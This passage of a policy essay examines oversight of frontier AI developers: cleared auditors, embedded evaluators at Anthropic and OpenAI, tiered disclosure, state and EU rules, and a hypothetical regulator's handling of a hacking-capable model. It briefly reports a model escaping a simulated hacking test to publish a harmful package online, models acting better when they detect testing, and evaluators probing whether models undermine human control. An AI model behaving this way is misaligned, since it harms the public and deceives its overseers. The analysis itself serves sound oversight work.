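Even a three-week audit at the lowest level would therefore need someone with a security clearance if it had to confirm the NSA's result, while a much deeper audit of the company's own safety work might not.

Contracts can protect very sensitive material. They can require auditors to work at the company on monitored laptops, and let only one or two of them see its most valuable secrets. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams", who see the other side's confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights is at an earlier stage. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems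 that weren't in commercial use.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies have started to allow this kind of access voluntarily. Six of them signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, each promising to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it. This is a limited question, since controls can operate as intended and still not cover every risk. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or test method, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, so each company can choose its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this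 kind of gap a giant loophole and reasonably asks who audits the AI auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits.

Anthropic has gone furthest, giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

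Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report.

METR's terms came from hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this. The companies also worried that evaluators would take secrets to a rival, and one proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

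OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But each has a specific task and limited time. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

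In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and no standards for this work exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company has plausibly kept its promise under the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger one.

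Restrictions on conversation matter because employees often know what an auditor should look for. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

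These arrangements do not appear to depend on security clearances. They suggest that a contract can give an auditor deep access, but that the company decides how deep that access goes.

### Why some auditors would still need clearances

A contract with a developer does not give an auditor access to the NSA. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its model has completed the government's review. An auditor working under contract can compare the model on sale with the company's record of what it submitted, but she can't find out what the NSA tested or how the model scored. A cleared auditor could check that the NSA tested the same version, with the same abilities switched on, and that the company reported the result accurately. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at the second assurance level develop statistical "signatures" of a model to confirm that customers get the model they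 audited. If that works, auditors could use the same method to check the copy that went to the government.

Evaluators who work with several developers may also notice weaknesses that officials miss, such as a hacking task that most new models have already seen in training. The NSA might trust a cleared auditor more than one who has only signed a company contract, because leaking classified information can lead to prison.

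Clearing auditors to see secret tests wouldn't make them better at their job or make the tests more predictive. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about a model's behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Foreign researchers

In general, only US citizens can get a personal clearance. The government may give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access, but only up to the Secret level. The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. The location of a first degree doesn't establish citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans, but an auditor that could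 hire only citizens would lose many good candidates.

The obvious solution is a mixed team, in which only some members have clearances. If Lantern had ten technical staff and only three were eligible for clearance, all ten could design tests and study the developer's material, subject to export controls, while the three compared the results with the NSA's. This works as long as the classified part of the job is small. But the other seven couldn't question what their colleagues concluded from the classified files, so the three should have different specialities, and at least one should be able to rerun a hacking test. The government could help by declassifying old test tasks so that the whole team could examine them.

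### Losing a clearance

An auditor who needs a clearance to work could lose that work by annoying the government. The leading case on clearance denials is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a base that refitted nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions and drinking problems, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the federal board that hears such dismissals couldn't review the Navy's reasons for refusing. The court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who can be trusted is the executive's job.

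In April 2025 President Trump showed how this discretion could affect an auditor. He revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former government cybersecurity chief who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so it could carry on much as before, but an auditor that mainly did classified work would have had to stop.

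Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed his critics. One was Jenner & Block, which later advised developers on Executive Order 14409. Trial judges struck down the orders against four firms that year, and the government appealed. Judges are therefore willing to intervene in some cases of apparent retaliation, but a small nonprofit that sued might run out of money before it won.

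Employees of defence contractors can ask for a hearing before a Pentagon administrative judge if their clearance is revoked through the ordinary process. Congress could give auditors a statutory right to appeal to a court. *Egan* allows for this, since the Supreme Court said judges should be reluctant to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The statute could let an auditor keep her access until the court ruled, except in an emergency, and require the government to announce every revocation even if it kept the reasons secret. A president would probably argue that the Constitution gives him control over access to secrets, and parts of *Egan* support him. It would therefore be safer not to depend on the appeal. If several firms had cleared staff, and each did most of its work under contract, the government couldn't end the audits by removing one critic.

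### Who pays the auditor

The auditor also depends on the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and that the two already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the company would still control access.

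Even if an auditor's payment can't depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In other industries, auditors limit this risk by avoiding clients who provide more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for that. A firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same from each would still get about 17% of its income from each client.

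Pooled funding would separate the auditor's income from any one client. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and an independent board could assign the auditors and pay them. Publicly traded American companies already fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, though they still choose those auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For audits at the third assurance level and above, they would also require funding from a source other than the audited company.

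The fund's board would then need protection from the industry that finances it. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reports on auditors' independence would help, but Congress would also want to know how often an agency had refused or withdrawn an auditor's clearance, because pooled funding does not reduce an auditor's dependence on its sponsoring agency.

### Findings that nobody can publish

A cleared auditor may need permission from both the developer and the government before she can disclose anything. Reuters saw one contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. If the audit also used classified material, the government could block the report too. Either party could block the whole report without believing that all of it was secret.

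METR's experience suggests that a partial report can still be useful. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. Readers learned something important that they couldn't have found out themselves, but they had to trust METR for much of it.

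The law could at least guarantee a public verdict. Before an audit began, the government, the developer and the auditor would agree on a short form with no secrets in it. The form would list the model, the assurance level, whether the developer's claims were true, false or impossible to confirm, and whether anyone had refused the auditor access. Apollo Research has negotiated a voluntary version of this last item, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

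The auditor should publish the verdict on a fixed date without further approval. If a failure exposed a weakness that attackers could use, the auditor could delay the verdict for a few weeks while the developer fixed it, but should state in the public notice that the verdict is late. Otherwise a company could advertise its good results and leave the bad ones in security review indefinitely. Hospitals and banks could then treat a model with no verdict as unaudited.

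## Releasing information in tiers

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different versions of the same information, from the full text to a public summary. The short public verdict on an audit is one example. Governments have released secrets this way for decades. The usual problem is that the people who hold the secret also write the public version, and anyone else who has read both versions isn't free to say how they differ.

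### Six ways to release part of a secret

The office that writes a public report decides what goes into its classified annex. The committee that receives both can compare them. An office that wants to avoid trouble can put everything important in the annex. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report publicly on who was responsible for the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The director's office sent a classified annex instead and said it couldn't publish more without endangering sources and methods. A year later a new director published a four-page assessment concluding that the Saudi crown prince had approved the operation.

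In a supervised reading room, people can read a document but not take a copy. The document's owner decides what to put in the room, and readers can check a public version only against their notes and memory. The European Union and the United States used such rooms for the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a treaty they negotiated from 2013 to 2016 and never finished. At first only a few members of the European Parliament could read the most sensitive papers. Every member gained access in December 2015, and early in 2016 the German economics ministry opened a room for national legislators. These legislators gave up their phones, left their staff outside and had about two hours at a time to read dense legal English. They could take notes but not copy passages.

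More legislators could therefore read the texts, but they didn't have the time or expert help to judge them, and they couldn't tell voters exactly what they objected to. Greenpeace leaked 248 pages to the public in May 2016.

Courts protect company secrets with a better version of the reading room. In European competition cases, a judge can set up a confidentiality ring, a named group who may see the other side's documents. The EU's highest court accepted this method in the *RegioJet* case (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The group often consists of outside lawyers and experts, who are skilled at finding fault with the documents and are paid to do so.

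A redacted version is the original with passages blacked out, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The document's holder decides what to redact, but in a FOIA case a judge can read the full text and overrule those decisions. In 2020 Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, reviewed the full text of Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election because he doubted the attorney general's public account of it. He upheld most of the redactions but ordered the Justice Department to release some passages, well over a year after the report came out.

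An unclassified summary is written afresh, so readers can't see where material was left out. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraqi weapons that drew on a classified estimate but left out hedges and dissents from it. Legislators could read both documents, but reportedly few read the full estimate, and those who did couldn't quote it. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

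In American criminal courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors ask to replace secret evidence with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would tend to prove. The judge compares the substitute with the original. If the defence already knows the secret and wants to use it at trial, the judge may accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the judge rejects it, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss some of the charges or the whole case.

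This happened to Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over the Iran-Contra affair. The judge found the proposed substitutes inadequate, the attorney general refused to release the originals, and the judge dismissed the case in November 1989. The dismissal may have freed a guilty man, but it kept the government from convicting him with an inadequate summary. A similar standard would suit AI. A summary for hospitals would be good enough if it led them to substantially the same decision about buying a model as the full report would.

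An agency that publishes aggregate statistics chooses what to count, and outsiders can check the totals only if someone else is counting too. In July 2016 the Obama administration reported that 473 strikes outside war zones, mostly by drones, had killed between 64 and 116 civilians since 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working from press and local reports, had estimated at least 380. The gap gave legislators something specific to ask about, such as whom officials counted as a fighter, though it didn't prove the government wrong. Obama had ordered yearly updates, but President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019.

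Even when a release date is set in advance, whoever holds the information may still withhold parts of it when the date arrives. In 1989 the State Department published the volume of its official history of American foreign policy that covered Iran in the early 1950s, but left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. The chair of the department's advisory committee of historians resigned in protest. In 1991 Congress required the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable" and gave cleared historians a role in reviewing what the department withheld. The department did not publish a volume on the coup until 2017.

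### Publishing the trigger and hiding the test

A government can also divide a rule into tiers, publishing the condition that brings a model under review and keeping the test secret. De Mooy finds a precedent in export controls. For decades the United States has published the technical limits above which companies may need a licence to sell encryption or computer hardware abroad, while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

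For the most common kind of encryption, the main export limit is a key length of 56 bits. A manufacturer knows the key length of its own product, so it can work out its obligations without learning how the NSA breaks codes. People naturally suspect that the NSA can break whatever the government lets companies export freely, so the limit hints at the NSA's abilities but doesn't reveal its methods.

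Companies can also design products to fall just below a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing performance and on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the limit. The government rewrote the rule a year later. Defenders of secret thresholds can fairly cite this case, though Nvidia's workaround was public, which made the flaw in the rule easy to identify and fix.

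Secrecy wouldn't necessarily stop a determined developer either, if the developer can ask whether its own models are covered, as Executive Order 14409 allows. Each answer narrows the range where the threshold could be. On a scale of 100 points, seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers would locate it to within a point. In practice, the developer couldn't measure its models on the government's scale that precisely, and officials might notice a string of oddly similar models. But large companies that submit many models would still learn far more about the threshold than a small company submitting its first.

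Hacking ability is harder to measure than key length, so a public trigger for AI probably needs two parts. The first is a threshold for computing power, such as California's 10^26 operations, which New York has copied, or the EU's 10^25. De Mooy calls such a figure a screen, not a definition of risk, because better algorithms and additional training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without taking it past the threshold. The second would be a published description of the dangerous ability, with some practice tasks. A model that met either condition would go to the secret test.

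The trigger should err on the side of catching too many models, because testing a harmless model delays it by a few weeks, while missing a dangerous one means nobody tests it. The EU publishes its criteria, unlike the federal order, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

A secret test can also stop matching its published trigger. Officials who announce a test of hacking ability could add tasks on political persuasion without telling anyone, so a cleared overseer has to compare the tasks with the published description.

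### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Senate Bill 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, lets developers make their own redactions but requires them to explain what they redact. They don't have to send the unredacted originals to the state, and nobody has the job of comparing the two versions. The attorney general can sue a large developer for a penalty of up to $1 million over a materially false or misleading statement. But he would have trouble noticing from the public version alone that a redaction had made a statement misleading.

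Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

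Under the law, a "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this. A worrying test result doesn't count, so the incident rules don't require a developer to tell the state if it finds that an unreleased model can carry out a serious cyberattack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version went well beyond California's law. It would have given two state agencies unredacted safety protocols and required a yearly independent audit with a redacted public report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.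 Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains none of these requirements. Its redaction clause is almost identical to California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A new state office can also add reporting and publication rules, so it could bring back some of what legislators removed. From 2028, the office must send a yearly report to legislative leaders of both parties.

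In the EU, regulators receive much more. The AI Act creates separate tiers of information for authorities, for companies that build on a model and for the public (Margoni and King, 2026). The European Commission's code of practice (2025) adds detail for the most capable models. Under the code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a full Model Report on such a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact the report only where a national security law requires it. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that developers who follow it comply with the act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

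The public may get much less information in Europe. A developer has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The exception for national security could also affect American developers. If the NSA classified its test result for a model, the developer would probably have to leave the result out of its report to the AI Office.

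| | The public | The regulator | Nobody outside the company, unless it agrees or an authority demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release, with redactions | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents | Full assessments, test records and unredacted originals |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same, with faster incident reports and details of ownership | The same, unless the new office adds rules |
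| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training content; a summary of the Model Report if necessary | Full Model Report; serious incidents; other technical records on request | Material that national security law keeps from the AI Office |

A recent case shows how much the definitions matter. In a 2026 hacking test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real internet. The earliest of several such incidents went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, who had written to the company for answers. California's definition probably doesn't cover the incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage seems to have been far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The EU's code asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks,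 within five days.

### How developers redact their own risk reports

Some developers publish more than these laws require, and let outsiders check what they leave out. In a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. The company's technical staff, an internal stress-testing team and METR could all read the full version. METR (2025) compared drafts with and without the redactions and found the cuts justified on balance.

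The second ground requires a judgement about the public's interest, and the company making that judgement has money at stake, so an outside reader is most useful here, particularly one willing to disagree. METR (2026) read the full version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". But it thought several supporting claims were weak. In particular, the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell it was being tested. Anyone who reads the public version can now look for that weakness.

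For another review, METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and read five passages that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each place where nonpublic evidence affected its conclusions. Other overseers could copy this practice, which takes little effort and shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

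Some redactions leave the public with very little information. The contents page of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic lists an appendix whose title and text are both redacted. In August the company withheld an entire incident from its next report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had asked a version of its own model Claude to review the draft, and the review included the objection that the incident was among the most informative about the model's behaviour and that the company could have published a less detailed account. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, although Anthropic did print the criticism. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside audit of the report but had not.

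### One test result, five audiences

Suppose Congress passes a law under which, if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, its developer can't release it widely until the regulator finds that its safeguards work. The regulator tests Heron, an unreleased model from an imaginary developer called Calder. In 6 of 20 attempts, Heron takes control of a simulated electricity network. One attempt uses a previously unknown flaw in real remote-access software. The regulator had passed an earlier version of Heron in March.

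The maker of the software should hear about the flaw on the same day, since only it can fix the program. The regulator keeps the full record, including the tasks, the prompts, the logs of all 20 attempts, the working attack, the exact version of Heron and Calder's own test results. Within a week it sends the congressional committee this classified report:

> Heron took control of a simulated electricity network in 6 of 20 attempts without human help. The law therefore bars its wide release. One attempt used a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software, which the maker expects to fix by 14 May. Calder found the same ability in February and did not tell us. We passed an earlier version in March and are investigating why. Two of our nine testers think the simulated defences were too weak to justify this result. We have granted no waivers. Members and their cleared staff may read the full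 record in our office and take notes.

Lantern, the imaginary nonprofit auditor, gets the tasks, the logs and supervised access to the same version of Heron, so it can repeat some of the attempts. It also gets the drafts for the other audiences, because it has to confirm those drafts are faithful. It doesn't need intelligence about which foreign hackers might want the model.

Allied governments need to protect their own networks. But some of them run hacking operations too, and might use the flaw before the maker fixes it. They get this:

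> A new American AI model can take over an electricity control network without human help. It is not on sale and, as far as we know, has not been stolen. Until 14 May, please restrict remote access to control systems as the attached instructions describe. We will send details of a software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. Your test laboratory may run its own tasks on the model at our site.

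The public notice appears within two weeks:

> Heron, an unreleased model from Calder, can break into a well-defended network without human help. It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. Calder may not release Heron widely until we find that its safeguards work. Calder may appeal this decision. Calder knew of this ability in February and did not tell us. We passed an earlier version in March and will publish our reasons by 1 July. Two of our nine testers disagree with the result. Lantern has read the full record and confirms that nothing we left out would change the meaning of this notice. We will publish the tasks when we retire them, and no later than April 2028.

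The notice leaves out the kind of network, the flaw and the tasks. It includes the March mistake and the testers' dissent, which embarrass the regulator but don't help an attacker. A regulator writing alone would be tempted to leave out both, as the Iraq paper left out its caveats, but Lantern could then refuse to confirm the notice. The hardest choice is whether to name Calder, since thieves would then know where to look, but customers who use Calder's other models have a strong reason to want the name.

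No existing law would require this notice. California requires a public summary only when a developer releases a model, and the EU's code sets the same deadline for the full Model Report. If Calder were already using Heron internally, California's emergency office might get a confidential summary within about three months.

### Can an attacker piece the fragments together?

Officials often reply that harmless facts can add up to a harmful one, an argument known as the mosaic theory. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions because a foreign spy service might combine them with other information.

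People have pieced together secrets from information that was not itself secret. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out much of the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. In 2018 a student noticed that a public map of jogging routes outlined military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. The map showed only combined data from users of the fitness company Strava, so even statistics can expose a secret.

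But officials can make the argument about any fact, and outsiders can rarely disprove it. In a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Pozen criticised courts for deferring too readily to such speculative claims. The Obama administration's classification order sets a stricter test. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts only if the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standard for secrecy, so they need to say what the combination would reveal.

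In the Heron example, somebody could see that a software company fixed its remote-access program on 14 May and guess that Heron had found the flaw. The guess would do little harm by then, because attackers already study software updates to find flaws in the old version, and the notice wouldn't make that much easier. Rival laboratories would also learn from the notice that a model can find such flaws, which might encourage them to try the same. That is a real risk, but it comes from a single fact rather than a mosaic of several.

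Before publishing a notice, the regulator can test whether it would help someone piece together a secret from public information. It gives one team everything already public and asks them to reconstruct the secret, then gives a second team the same task and material plus the draft notice. If the second team does no better, the notice probably adds little. AI models will make it easier for attackers to search through scattered documents, but the regulator can use the same models in its test. It should repeat the test every year on everything it has released, because notices that are harmless individually may help reveal the secret once there are 20 of them.

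The mosaic theory also counts against dividing the secret record too finely among overseers. At least one of them has to see all of it. If the committee knew only about the waivers, the auditor only about the tests and the inspector general only about the complaints, they might all miss that the one company with a waiver was also the one whose staff had complained.

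## Where AI companies differ from intelligence agencies

Cleared auditors, closed tribunals and classified annexes come from the world of spies. The case for using them on AI companies is an argument from analogy:

1. Intelligence agencies and frontier AI developers both hold secrets that could do serious harm if they got out.
2. Oversight by cleared outsiders has worked tolerably well for intelligence agencies.
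3. It will therefore work tolerably well for AI developers.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if AI companies and intelligence agencies share whatever made the oversight work. Dangerous secrets are the reason for having overseers with security clearances, but they don't explain why some of them succeeded. American overseers did best when they could get documents, had staff with time to read them, and could act against the agency through a court order, a change in the law or a public report. AI companies may be quite different in these respects.

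The analogy between AI companies and intelligence agencies matters when somebody proposes to oversee an AI developer as if it were an intelligence agency. It isn't needed when the NSA tests a model under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA is an intelligence agency doing classified work, and its usual overseers can question it about the testing as they would about its other work.

### Companies have rights and rivals

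Congress can cut the CIA's budget, rewrite its powers or abolish it, and the agency can't go to court to stop it, whereas an AI company can challenge a law that regulates it. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners could be punished for refusing before they had a chance to get a neutral review. Courts are more tolerant of surprise inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms dealing. Congress could try to add frontier AI to that list, but a developer would probably sue.

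Trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government disclosing data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality when it received the data, but not if the company had known when it submitted the data that disclosure was possible. An AI law should therefore specify, before any developer submits information, what will become public.

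These rights slow an overseer down, but they also give someone outside the government a way to challenge an unfair secret rule. AI companies also have competitors, which the CIA does not, and a developer that hears of a rival's secret waiver has a strong reason to complain.

The profit motive mostly makes oversight harder. A company can lobby to weaken its overseer, and banks are doing so now. Hill (2026) reported in *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* that the industry wants sharper limits on when regulators can lower a bank's confidential rating, and perhaps no separate rating of its managers. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter in which several senators asked about reports that Michelle Bowman, who runs bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, had pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. The letter doesn't establish that she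 did, but if it happened, the public would have had little chance of noticing because examiners do most of their work in confidence.

### Secrets that start outside the state

An intelligence agency's files are government records, which it generally has to keep. An AI developer's secrets start out on its own servers, and it can often decide what to write down and how long to keep it. This makes oversight harder, because an overseer has to find out what records exist before asking for them. But the developer can show most of its secrets to anyone it trusts, without waiting months for a security clearance.

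Giving the secrets to the government also creates a second copy that someone could steal. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, told Congress that an intruder had accessed its email accounts and highly sensitive information about the banks it examined. In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that examiners could read the most sensitive material, such as diagrams of a bank's computer network, at the bank or through the bank's own systems. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests that the breach was part of the reason for this change, though the agencies didn't say so. A bank can ask for this treatment but can't refuse to show the material, and examiners can still keep a copy if their supervisors approve. In *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of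 highly sensitive information during bank* (2026), the regulators also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of discovering a breach of the regulators' files.

The same arrangement would work for model weights, but an examiner would have to make sure that the developer had given her the right model to run.

### What customers can discover

Anyone can try an AI model once it is on sale, whereas nobody outside the government could try out the NSA's database of phone records. This makes secret oversight easier for AI, because outsiders can check the overseer's work. Suppose a regulator clears a model after a secret test, and a week later a university team gets it to break into a practice network. The public then learns something about the quality of the test without seeing any of its tasks.

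Outsiders' checks don't cover internal models or versions without safeguards, and a model may have a dangerous ability that outsiders fail to find.

Public opinion may also have some influence on classified systems. In her Just Security essay, Deeks points out that companies such as Google and OpenAI sell to both the public and the government. If customers object to a product sold to the public, the company may change what it develops, which would also change what security agencies can buy.

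### Models that change within months

The Senate's study of CIA interrogation took about five years to reach the public, but the facts it examined did not change in that time. The secret interpretation of Section 215 lasted even longer, so one careful review would have covered years of practice. A study of a frontier AI model that took as long would describe a product several generations old. Overseers of AI therefore need continuing access and the authority to act on incomplete evidence. The fast pace of AI development also helps in one way, because many AI secrets soon become safe to publish.

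### When the regulator wants the product

The government can be both a customer and a regulator of AI companies, as it has always been of intelligence agencies. The president, for example, is supposed to keep the CIA within the law but also wants its reports. The difference with AI is that the ability that worries the regulator may be the same one the government wants to buy. A model that is very good at hacking threatens hospitals and power companies, but might be extremely useful to the NSA.

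Officials who both buy AI models and decide whether they can be released could clear a model too easily because they wanted it. They could also delay its release to keep an advantage over foreign governments, and describe the delay as a safety measure. A developer with a large defence contract might not complain about either. But the government can also use its position as a customer to write inspection rights into a contract, which avoids a court fight over whether it may demand them by law. Those rights might cover only the version it buys. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping officials who buy models out of release decisions.

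### The double black box

Even an honest overseer with full access may not understand what she sees. Deeks describes this problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. One box is official secrecy, which hides national security decisions from the public. The other is AI, because even its programmers generally can't explain how it reached a particular result. The book is about how the government uses AI, and only indirectly about regulating the companies that make it.

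A Senate investigator with all the CIA's cables can often work out who ordered something and why, but an AI model's weights are a very long list of numbers that can't be read for reasons in this way. This is a serious difference, since the American oversight system assumes that access to the records leads to an explanation. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) describes some of the consequences Deeks expects. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn that an intelligence report came from an AI tool, or why an automated weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

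Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, asked at the September 2025 discussion whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the highly sensitive techniques that intelligence agencies already use. He has a point, since an experienced analyst can't always explain why she distrusts a source either. But an overseer can question the analyst and hold her responsible. With a model, the overseer can instead run the same case a thousand times with small changes, which is impossible with a person and may show when the model fails, though not why.

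Deeks's main remedy is a law modelled on the one for covert action. It would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security and the executive to report certain decisions to Congress. It would also ban AI from nuclear command and control. She would add a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and perhaps an expert board similar to the privacy board. She also wants the executive to practise "radical transparency" about how it intends to use AI. Most of these remedies concern procedure because Deeks thinks people agree on procedures more easily than on substance, according to Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026). She doubts that international agreements would do much, since they would be hard to enforce.

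Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, supports much of this but doubts that the covert-action model fits, because it assumes separate actions that an official can report one by one. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run all day. Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs require notice, and might lack the expertise to judge them. For AI companies, this objection applies more to internal use than to release. A company releases a model on a particular date, but its engineers may use an unreleased one continuously.

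Patel also worries that "radical transparency" could produce boilerplate. She wants more specific disclosures, such as unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that agencies had to compile under a 2024 presidential memorandum. She points to the release of so many FISA court rulings, which suggests that the government can reveal more about AI than people assume.

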